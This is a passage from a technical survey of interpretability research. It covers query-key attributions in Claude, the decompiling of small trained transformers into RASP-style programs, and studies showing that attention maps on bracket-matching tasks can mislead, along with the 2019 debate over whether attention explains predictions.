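For a chosen head and pair of positions, they multiply the attention score of each pair of features by the two activations on that prompt, and list the products by size. They call these products query-key attributions. They also list terms for the constant part of the vectors and for the autoencoder's error, so that everything on the list adds up to the head's actual attention score. To find the heads worth examining, they calculate how much of one feature's influence on another passes through each head.

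Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs treated attention patterns as given, so they sometimes left out the interesting part. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the old graph showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally". The attributions show that the heads attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only in the keys and only for the 3% to 10% of heads that mattered most. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to alter this many heads because others compensated. When they froze the attention of the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough.

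The researchers also studied how Claude answers yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two go together, and another set does so when they clash. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first set and lowers it in the second, and "red" does the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. They had expected Claude to recall the colour of bananas first and then compare, but found no clear sign of that. The same heads appeared to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

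These interventions test faithfulness more strongly than predicting whether a feature is active, and they are made in the middle of a much more capable model. However, they support a description of the model's behavior on only one prompt. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role in the example and generally do not expect them to have only that role elsewhere. A person still has to choose the prompt, read the list and interpret prose labels on the features. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues could see that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature but not how Claude had computed that feature, because the autoencoders' errors hid the earlier steps.

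A list of attributions also doesn't fully explain an attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores of all the other tokens too. On the Twitter address, the list for "com" and "://" would look normal, and the explanation for the lost attention would be in the list for "com" and "twitter". Kamath and colleagues have all these lists but no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory effects that matter, so they look for them by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive viewer for heads that some of the same researchers released in May 2026. The viewer shows a head's behaviour across the whole range of data instead of on one prompt, but a person still has to inspect the results.

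Both approaches also depend on which features the autoencoder finds. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, don't use an autoencoder. They choose a property and, for each pair of tokens, multiply every entry of the query by every entry of the key to get a square table of products. They average these tables over pairs that match in that property and subtract the average over pairs that don't. A singular value decomposition of the difference then gives the directions through which the property affects attention.

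They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask, for example, where the jam is. The heads that found the right box used two signals, the object's identity and its order in the list. Order took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping both signals between the right box and a wrong one moved most of the attention to the wrong one, while swapping random directions had almost no effect. The method also splits each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity and a remainder, which shows how much the description misses. However, the researcher has to name the property in advance, and would find the Twitter exception only if they already suspected it.

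## Whole small transformers decompiled into short programs

Researchers have converted some very small transformers, as whole networks, into single programs that give the same answers. They call this decompiling, after the software tools that turn a compiled program back into readable source code. Unlike a description of one head or feature, such a program can show how the parts of a model work together to produce an answer. The programs are usually written in a version of RASP.

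### Three operations that mirror a transformer

Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 so that people could reason about transformers without handling weights. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (called indices), and builds new sequences from them. This one marks every letter that repeats the letter before it:

```
before   = select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
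previous = aggregate(before, tokens)
repeated = (tokens == previous)
```

The `select` operation compares a key at every position with a query at every position and records which pairs meet a condition. Here a pair counts if the key's position is one less than the query's. The `aggregate` operation collects a value from the selected positions, and averages the values if there are several. The last line is an element-wise operation, which handles each position separately. For the word "bell", the program gives:

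| tokens | b | e | l | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous | – | b | e | l |
| repeated | no | no | no | yes |

The three operations correspond to the query-key part of a head, its output-value part and the feed-forward layer. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, uses this correspondence to turn RASP programs into transformer weights.

A trained transformer can solve a task differently from a program written for the same task. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in their programs with that of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and the two matched only partly for reversing a string. To find out what a trained model does, one has to start from its weights.

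### Earlier decompilers

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that converts recurrent networks into Python. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. MIPS searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly and rewrites its weights in a simpler form that behaves identically. If the hidden states fall into clusters, MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers and looks for short formulas that lead from one state to the next. For adding two binary numbers, it found:

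```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next two input digits, b is the digit carried from the previous column, and a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of the digits are 1. This is ordinary column addition with carrying.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from input-output examples, solved 30. MIPS could not decompile networks that find the most common number in a list, because those networks stored continuous quantities instead of discrete states. Transformers are likely to cause the same problem more often, because attention heads compute weighted averages. Michaud and colleagues left transformers to future work.

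Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, decompiled only transformers that Tracr had compiled. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer to recover each program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced 26% exactly and produced a program that behaved like the original in 73% of cases. When it received the correct preceding code at every step, it reproduced 30% exactly.

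Those scores are weak evidence of how well the decompiler would work on ordinary models. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zeros in an orderly arrangement, while training produces dense weights with no obvious structure. Their decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the transformers it decompiled.

Another option is to change the subject model. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained modified transformers that convert directly into code. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a specially designed "Discrete Transformer". These designs guarantee that there is a program to find, so finding one doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

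### Rewriting the weights as code

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) worked with small GPT-2-style transformers trained in the standard way. In their ICML slides, they describe their method as the first they know of that converts such models to RASP.

They use their own dialect of RASP, called D-RASP. Ordinary RASP either selects a position or doesn't, while D-RASP scores each position and applies the softmax, as a real attention head does. D-RASP has a fourth operation, `project`, which turns a variable into scores for the next token.

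Every D-RASP program begins with two variables. At each position, `token` is a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the current token. The variable `pos` does the same for positions. The model's initial vector is a matrix E times `token` plus a matrix P times `pos`, so the attention score between a position i and an earlier position s splits into four terms:

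```
score(i, s) =  token(i)ᵀ A₁ token(s)  +  token(i)ᵀ A₂ pos(s)
             + pos(i)ᵀ A₃ token(s)    +  pos(i)ᵀ A₄ pos(s)
```

Each A is a table that a program computes by multiplying the model's weight matrices. A₁ has a row and a column for every token, and since `token` contains a single 1, the first term looks up the one cell that gives how strongly one token attends to another. The size of the tables doesn't depend on the length of the model's internal vectors. Each term becomes a `select` line, and the head also needs two `aggregate` lines, one to collect tokens and one to collect positions.

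Layer normalisation gets in the way of this split. Before each attention and feed-forward step, the model subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so one can't normalise the token part and the position part separately and then add them. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a constant:

```
γ (x − mean) / √(σ² + ε) + β     becomes     γ′ (x − mean) + β
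```

They prove that if this change doesn't affect a model's behaviour, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the model. They have to test whether this condition holds for each model.

### From 16 million lines to three

The exact translation is far too long to read. Each head can collect every existing variable from earlier positions, which creates a new version of that variable. Four heads therefore produce five versions of each, counting the original. Huang and colleagues also try to split the feed-forward layer into a separate function for each variable, which doubles the number of variables. Each layer thus multiplies the number by ten, and every head in the next layer compares all possible pairs.

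| Layer | Variables at the start | Pairs per head | Pairs for four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 | 16,000,000 |

With the other operations included, a model with four layers of four heads each becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines, even though its task, naming the most frequent letter in a string, is simple.

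Huang and colleagues shorten the program by intervention. They attach a gate to each connection, and closing the gate replaces what flows through it with a constant that is the same at every position. Training adjusts the gates and the constants together to minimise

```
KL(original output ‖ pruned output)  +  λ × (expected number of open gates)
```

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions, and the second penalises length. Training picks the constants that disrupt the model least, so they disrupt it less than the zeros used in ordinary ablation. The researchers prune in stages to avoid writing out millions of lines. They start with connections between whole heads and layers, then expand only what is left into separate paths and then into pairs of variables. The same training also sets the constants for layer normalisation.

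They then try to replace each remaining table with a named pattern, called a primitive, from a small library. For example, the primitive `k==q` means "attend to positions where the key equals the query", and `k==q-1` applied to positions means "attend to the previous position". Another library, for the feed-forward functions, includes a primitive that keeps only the largest entry of a list. If no primitive works, they simplify the table by pushing its entries towards zero and whole numbers.

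For the most frequent letter, this leaves three lines, shown here without the special treatment of markers such as the one that opens the text:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty brackets mean there is no `select`, so every position gets equal attention and `a1` holds each letter's share of the text. The second line uses each share as that letter's score, so the most common letter scores highest. A one-layer model with four heads, whose full translation has 56 lines, gave an equivalent program.

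### How closely a program must match

Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the original model at every position where the model had to learn an answer. Because one different token makes the whole input a mismatch, a program that agreed with the model on 99.9% of tokens would match on only about 90% of inputs with 100-token answers, if its errors were independent.

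Match accuracy compares the program's output with the model's rather than with the right answer, so a faithful program has to reproduce the model's mistakes. The researchers measure it on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. They vary the penalty on length to get a range of programs, then choose the shortest with a match accuracy of at least 90%, a threshold they say they set by common sense.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit between a program and an attention map, because the program has to produce the model's answers by itself. The program also consists of parts of the original network, until the primitives replace some of them. Hayes and colleagues' Python programs, by contrast, replaced only attention maps.

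### Copying a list without repeats

One of the models learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. Its input might be 1 3 4 2 followed by a separator, after which it should write 1 3 4 2 and an end marker. The model has two layers with one head each, and decompiles into seven lines (with the special markers written as words):

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
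s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q), special_op=(k==START))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out), special_op=(ignore))
logits2 = project(op=(favour END))
prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

The first two lines are the first head. At each position, they store the previous token in `a1`, much as the "bell" program does. Suppose the model has already copied 1 and 3:

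| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 |
| Previous token (`a1`) | start | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 |

The current token is the 3 at position 7. Line 3 finds position 3, where the previous token was also a 3. Line 4 retrieves the token at that position, a 4, and line 5 makes it the prediction.

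The special cases handle the two ends of the list. At the separator there is nothing to match yet, so the second head attends to the position after the start marker, which holds the first number. After the final 2, the only position preceded by a 2 is the separator. Line 5 ignores markers, so no number gets a high score, and the constant preference in line 6 produces the end marker.

This is the mechanism of an induction head, which GPT-4 had failed to recognise in Neo and colleagues' study. Here the method recovered it without anyone looking for it, and assigned a primitive to every line that uses a table except the constant in line 6. The program also shows why the numbers must be unique. If 3 occurred twice, two positions would match and the head would blend the tokens that follow them.

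The paper reports a match accuracy of 94% for the program, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The program copies correctly on 100% of inputs (after rounding) and the original model on more than 99%, so the two should agree on about 99%. The lower number may come from comparing the program with the pruned model, which was right only 93% of the time.

For lists in which single numbers may repeat but pairs may not, the model needs to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues decompiled the model at two points in training and found different programs. At step 3,300, the model adds the scores from two separate comparisons, so a position that matches both scores highest. By the end of training, it uses a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into one variable and compares those variables instead. Its accuracy barely changed between the two points, so testing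 only its answers would not have revealed the change of method.

### Brackets up to four deep

Another model learned which symbols may come next in a string of nested brackets, where at most four brackets can be open at once. After "((", for example, either bracket is allowed, but the string can't end. The model has one layer of two heads and gives each symbol a separate score, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. A symbol is allowed if its score is above zero. The whole program is:

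```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

As in the program for the most frequent letter, attention is uniform. It produces a histogram of the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker in the text so far. The feed-forward layer turns these three shares into the three scores. The table shows some of the values that Huang and colleagues recorded, with example strings that produce them.

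| Text so far | Share of start marker | Share of "(" | Share of ")" | Score of "(" | Score of ")" | Score of end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 270.38 | −95.60 | 246.57 |
| | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 83.41 | −32.74 | 79.60 |
| (( | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 51.20 | 7.66 | −8.02 |
| (((( | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −9.56 | 6.22 | −9.10 |
| (()((( | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 | −7.44 | 6.36 | −9.06 |

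The signs follow three rules:

```
"(" is allowed if   #( − #)  <  4 × #start
")" is allowed if   #(  >  #)
end is allowed if   #(  =  #)
```

The start marker matters because the number of open brackets can't be calculated from shares alone. The marker occurs exactly once, so dividing the other shares by its share gives the actual counts. An attention sink provides a similar fixed quantity in the counting rules that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

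These rules describe the model's decision regions. Since each symbol gets its own yes or no, a boundary lies where one symbol's score crosses zero, and not where two answers tie. With no open brackets, the model allows "(" or the end. With one to three, it allows either bracket, and with four it allows only ")". One short function can therefore cover both where the model attends and how it decides:

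```python
def allowed_next(text):
    open_now = text.count("(") - text.count(")")
    symbols = set()
    if open_now < 4:
        symbols.add("(")
    if open_now > 0:
        symbols.add(")")
    if open_now == 0:
        symbols.add("end")
    return symbols
```

The two calls to `count` correspond to uniform attention, and the three conditions correspond to the decision boundaries. The function ignores order, so it treats ")(" exactly like "()" and allows the string to end. This limit is easy to miss in the model's test results because the training and test data contained only valid strings. Running the original model on ")(" would show whether it does the same.

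The boundaries are also very close together in long texts. Once a text has 150 symbols, one more bracket changes a share by less than 0.007, so the feed-forward layer has to react sharply to tiny differences. The program's match accuracy was 99% on texts of up to 150 symbols.

The automatic output doesn't include the inequalities. No primitive fitted the feed-forward layer, so the program calls `element_wise_op` with a neural network inside. Huang and colleagues worked out the inequalities by looking at sample inputs and outputs. A computer could finish the check, because valid texts of up to 150 brackets produce fewer than 400 combinations of the two counts.

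Models for other depths gave similar but longer programs, with nine lines for depth 2 and 14 for depth 12. Both programs contain heads that weight opening and closing brackets unequally, which theoretical work on bracket languages had shown to be possible. Other parts of each program must correct for this imbalance.

### Which models gave a program

Huang and colleagues trained models on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150. A model counted as generalising to longer inputs if it was still at least 90% accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best.

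| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks without a generalising model were binary addition, copying strings with repeats, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s.

This pattern is what one would expect from the conjecture that a transformer generalises from short to long inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. The conjecture was about tasks, and the decompiled programs are evidence that the trained models do use such programs. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) concludes that models that generalise tend to be more interpretable, even though all the models are similar in size.

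The counts make some of the successes look more impressive than they are. Three of the nine programs for formal languages use no attention. One allows the same symbols at every position, and the other two look up the allowed symbols from the current token. Two of the published programs for algorithmic tasks also fell below the threshold when primitives replaced their tables, with match accuracies of 80% and 86%, although each task has another program above 90%.

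The link between generalisation and decompilation is also weaker when the random seed varies. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their seed. Of the 80 models, 56 generalised and the method decompiled 56 into programs, but these weren't always the same models. On a task with three interleaved strings of bits, the method decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised. On copying lists with unique pairs, all ten generalised but the method decompiled only seven.

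Comparing seeds also provides some of the best evidence that the programs capture something real. The ten models for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different patterns of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. A program doesn't record which head does each step, so it can show that two networks with different connections use the same algorithm.

### Why the other models gave no program

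Huang and colleagues think most of the failures reveal something about the models. They argue that a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on a complicated mix of heuristics, so there is no short program to find. To test this, they pruned the failed models with layer normalisation left intact, and most still needed a large share of their connections. The method also found no program for a language that requires the model to recall the last of several instructions, a task that theory predicts a related dialect of RASP can't express.

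But the failures on other languages suggest that the method can miss a program. The model for brackets up to three deep was 100% accurate at every length tested. Changing one number in the program for depth four would make it solve this task, and the method also succeeded for depths two and twelve. It failed at depth three because replacing the divisor in layer normalisation with a constant changed the model's answers. The same step caused the failures on the other four languages where a model generalised but gave no program. The pipeline can't tell whether these models use layer normalisation for part of the computation or use a simple algorithm that depends on it only incidentally.

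The test also puts models that don't generalise at a disadvantage. Two-thirds of the range of lengths lies beyond what the models saw in training, where the program has to reproduce the model's errors. A short program is unlikely to reproduce erratic errors, so the link between generalisation and readability is partly a result of how the test measures a match.

To find out how much, they took six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones, and looked for programs that only had to match the models on the short inputs. They could then decompile three of the six. For the other three, making layer normalisation linear still reduced the match accuracy to nearly zero. At least some models that don't generalise therefore have a readable program for familiar inputs, while others seem to be complicated even where they give the right answers. The programs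 for short inputs can't explain why a model fails on long ones, because they stop matching the model there.

A fairer test of the method would use transformers whose programs are known in advance, as some benchmarks built from RASP do. That would show how often the pruning misses a program the transformer implements.

### What people still have to read

In the published programs, the method replaced only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward functions with primitives. The rest appear as heat maps or sample inputs and outputs. On the project page, *Decompiling Transformers*, readers can click a line of code to see the plots behind it.

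A short program can therefore still contain a lot to understand. The sorting program has five lines, but the first depends on a table with more than 22,000 entries, one for each pair of tokens. Huang and colleagues saw from the heat map that each number attends most to the numbers slightly larger than itself, and from samples that the feed-forward layer then picks the strongest candidate. For the program that counts from one number to another, they tell readers to zoom in on a table to see that the pattern reverses in the separator's row.

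A person can sometimes recognise a pattern that no primitive in the library matches. In the task of copying a list in reverse, several tables resemble a primitive, but the method replaced only one. The researchers suspect that unusual behaviour on the special markers caused this. A larger library would help with such cases, but someone would first have to think of the patterns to add.

### The distance to language models

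Huang and colleagues haven't applied the method to language models. They doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training covers so much grammar and knowledge, but they suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are the best evidence for this, since they occur in real language models and do the same thing as the program for copying unique lists.

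Finding such programs in language models such as GPT-2 would be much harder than in the small models. By the researchers' formula, the full translation of GPT-2 small would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Staged pruning avoids writing them out, but it works only if most connections are unnecessary, and a language model may need different connections for different texts. The programs' tables would also be far larger, because GPT-2 has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, compared with at most about 150 for the models in the study. The method also assumes that a model adds a vector for each position to its input, as GPT-2 does, but many newer language models handle position differently.

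## Bracket-matching transformers whose attention patterns mislead

The decompiled program for brackets up to four deep attends equally to every token, so even a perfect description of its attention map would contain nothing about brackets. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that many different attention patterns can solve a bracket-matching task, and found that ordinary training produces a variety of them. This is a problem for any automatic method that uses only attention maps.

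### The bounded Dyck language

A Dyck language is the set of all strings of properly matched brackets. With round and square brackets, it includes "[()]" but not "([)]", where the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open. The depth at any point in a string is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The bounded language Dyck(k, D) has k types of bracket and a maximum depth of D, so Dyck(2, 4) includes "[()]" but excludes any string with brackets nested five deep.

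A model can check whether brackets of one type match by counting, but with two types it must also track which type to close. After "[()", the only possible closing bracket is "]", because "[" is the innermost bracket still open. A conventional program would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. A transformer can imitate this by attending from each position to the innermost open bracket. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like heads in 2020, and Yao and colleagues later constructed a transformer that works this way. Someone who saw this attention pattern in a trained model would probably conclude that the model uses the same algorithm.

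### Why matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues' main theorem concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. In such models, the second layer can distribute its attention over the opening brackets in almost any way, provided that every completed pair cancels out. A completed "()" does not affect which bracket must close next, so its net effect on the head's output has to be zero.

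To state this precisely, let s(q, k) be the attention score when bracket q attends to bracket k, where a bracket means a type at a particular depth. The balance condition is

```
s(q, open) − s(q, close)  =  s(q′, open) − s(q′, close)
```

for every matching pair (open, close) and any two closing brackets q and q′ that leave something open. If the model predicts the next bracket optimally in strings of every length, the condition must hold, as long as no bracket's value vector vanishes in layer normalisation. Conversely, if the condition holds and the first layer's vectors are linearly independent, one can choose the remaining weights so that the model predicts optimally.

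The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a result about formal languages that involves repeating part of a string any number of times. Take "[()" and "(()", which require different closing brackets, and insert β extra copies of "()" into each. The right answers stay the same. Suppose that each copy adds a vector w to the head's output, which was v before the insertion. The output is now v + βw, and layer normalisation rescales it to a fixed length. As β grows, the result approaches the direction of w, whatever v was. But only v contains the type of the outer bracket, so the model eventually makes nearly the same prediction for both strings and gets at least one wrong. Therefore w must be zero:

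```
exp(s(q, open)) · v(open)  +  exp(s(q, close)) · v(close)  =  0
```

The value vectors v(open) and v(close) don't depend on q, so the ratio of the two exponentials can't either. This gives the balance condition.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Dyck(2, 4) has eight kinds of opening bracket (two types at four depths), and with large enough queries and keys, the attention from a closing bracket can rank them in any order. The second layer's attention map can therefore be nearly random while the output stays correct. Equal attention to everything also satisfies the condition. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention in both layers can handle strings of any length, and models they trained with attention fixed this way were more than 99% accurate.

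Real models process only strings of limited length, and the researchers proved an approximate version for these, in which the permitted imbalance shrinks in proportion to the length. Their architecture is slightly unusual because it normalises the head's output before adding it to the residual stream. In the standard GPT design, a similar balance condition is necessary but does not guarantee perfect prediction at every length.

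### Two maps with the same answer

Take the string "[()" again, with a marker at the start, and consider the head's output at the final ")". Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors. The head writes u for the outer "[", v for the "(" and −v for the ")", and nothing for the start marker. The table gives two possible attention patterns, with invented numbers.

| Token | Vector written | Weight in map A | Weight in map B |
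|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| [ | u | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| ( | v | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ) | −v | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.7u | 0.1u |

Layer normalisation rescales both sums to u, so the feed-forward layer receives the same input and predicts "]" either way. (If several brackets are open, the sum mixes their vectors, and the feed-forward layer uses the current depth to pick out the innermost.)

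Map A looks like a stack, and an explainer model would probably write that the head finds the innermost open bracket. For map B, it might write that the head checks the pair that has just closed. Both descriptions of the attention are correct, but the same algorithm produces both maps. Completed pairs cancel, and the feed-forward layer uses what remains.

If the real head has map B, a program that produces map A scores only 0.25 on Hayes and colleagues' intersection over union, yet replacing map B with map A changes nothing. A program can also score well on this measure and still miss the attention that matters.

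### What training produces

A theorem about possible solutions does not show whether training favours the readable ones. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but their second-layer attention maps were mostly not stack-like. The maps changed with the random seed, the learning rate, whether the model had a position signal and how the first layer encoded bracket type and depth.

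To measure the variety, the researchers trained each kind of model from 40 random starting points and compared the attention maps for "]](((())))". They summed the squared differences between two runs' maps and averaged the sums over pairs of runs.

| Model | Average difference between runs |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position signal | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position signal | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
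| Randomly generated maps | 2.85 |

The standard models' attention maps differ from each other almost as much as random maps do, but this doesn't mean that each map is random. Random maps differ relatively little from each other because they spread their attention thinly, whereas two maps that put all their attention on different tokens differ by 2 in a single row. In a further experiment with three-layer models, the third-layer maps differed by about 24 on average, compared with 3.33 for random maps, so those runs must have had sharp patterns in different places.

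The low figure for the restricted first layer qualifies this finding. The main theorem describes these models, yet different seeds gave similar attention maps when the other settings were held fixed. Changing the learning rate or the encoding still changed the pattern, so the patterns can vary, but changing the seed alone doesn't always show this.

The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that penalised any change in a model's predictions when a completed nest of brackets came before the string. This made the models more balanced and more accurate on long strings. Among models trained without this term, those with a larger imbalance also tended to do worse on long strings, but this link disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with unfinished strings. Imbalance depends on the value vectors as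 well as the attention scores, so an attention map alone is not enough to calculate it.

### What follows for an automated describer

An automated description of an attention map can be completely accurate and still reveal nothing about the model's algorithm. Descriptions of two models may also differ even when both use the same algorithm. Better prompts or a stronger explainer model would not fix this, because the attention map doesn't contain the missing information.

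A familiar attention pattern can mislead as much as a blank one. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy a string of brackets, which it did with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer, attention went to closing brackets, and in another it avoided one kind of bracket altogether. A language model trained on many papers about bracket matching could easily describe these heads as tracking nesting. But copying requires no attention to other positions, since the residual stream already carries each token to its own output.

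Reading a single weight matrix has a similar limit. Wen and colleagues proved that one can approximate any transformer by deleting weights from a sufficiently large random one. Two transformers that compute different functions can therefore share an identical copy of any chosen matrix. This result matters less in practice than the one about attention, because nobody builds language models by pruning random networks.

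None of this rules out methods that analyse the whole network. Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict circuit-level work, and that readable patterns can still occur. A method that combined the attention scores with the value vectors could find the cancellation in the worked example, and so could an intervention. If the account is right, replacing the head's output on "[()" with its output on "(()" should change the predicted bracket from "]" to ")", and inserting another "()" should change nothing.

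But interventions don't always single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny feed-forward networks on simple logical functions so they could list every candidate explanation. In a network that computes "one or the other but not both", several subsets of neurons reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each subset had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also passed every causal test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in real language models, an uncertain answer often has several alternative circuits behind it, while a confident one has them less often. Which neurons appeared to matter also differed completely depending on whether they were zeroed or patched from other inputs.

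### The dispute of 2019

Researchers had already debated non-unique attention patterns in older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that had a single attention layer on top and classified texts or answered questions. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

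Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that recurrence caused the lower correlation, because the internal state at one word also contains information about others.

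For the second test, they shuffled the attention weights at random, then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the network attended mainly to "waste". The search moved the attention to other words, mostly "was", and the prediction stayed the same. But when a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

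Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them and found new weights for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one set of news articles, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones (0.960 against 0.964), so changing the weights there proved little. They then trained a simple model that processed each word separately and combined the words using a fixed set of weights. If the original weights identify important words, they should help this model more than the alternatives do. The table gives its F1 scores.

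| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The last row comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own objection. They trained complete networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The training succeeded, although the attention weights could not move as far from the original ones as in Jain and Wallace's search. The new weights were poor guides for the simple model on three of the four datasets, which suggests that the original weights had captured something about the words. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such networks should worry anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention.

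Wen and colleagues' experiments strengthen the sceptical side because all their models came from training, with no later changes to the weights. Their uniform-attention models also raise a problem beyond whether there can be several explanations, because a uniform attention map provides none.

### Predicting behaviour on unseen strings

An attention pattern that doesn't explain a model's algorithm may still help to predict its behaviour. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of round brackets were valid. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by only counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules give different answers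 for strings such as "))((", where the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

Li and colleagues examined attention only on familiar kinds of string. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, which is the information needed to check nesting. The researchers predicted that models with such a head would apply the nesting rule to the new strings. They compared this prediction with one based on five general statistics, such as the largest attention weight, and another based only on the training settings. Each score is the probability that a predictor ranks a random model that applies the nesting rule above a random model that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

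| Predictor | Randomly chosen new models | New models with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The second column is the fairer test. One-layer models make the first column easier because they never learned the nesting rule or had such a head. Attention clearly helps with unseen settings, but the general statistics did as well as the readable head. A program could make these predictions without describing the pattern in words.

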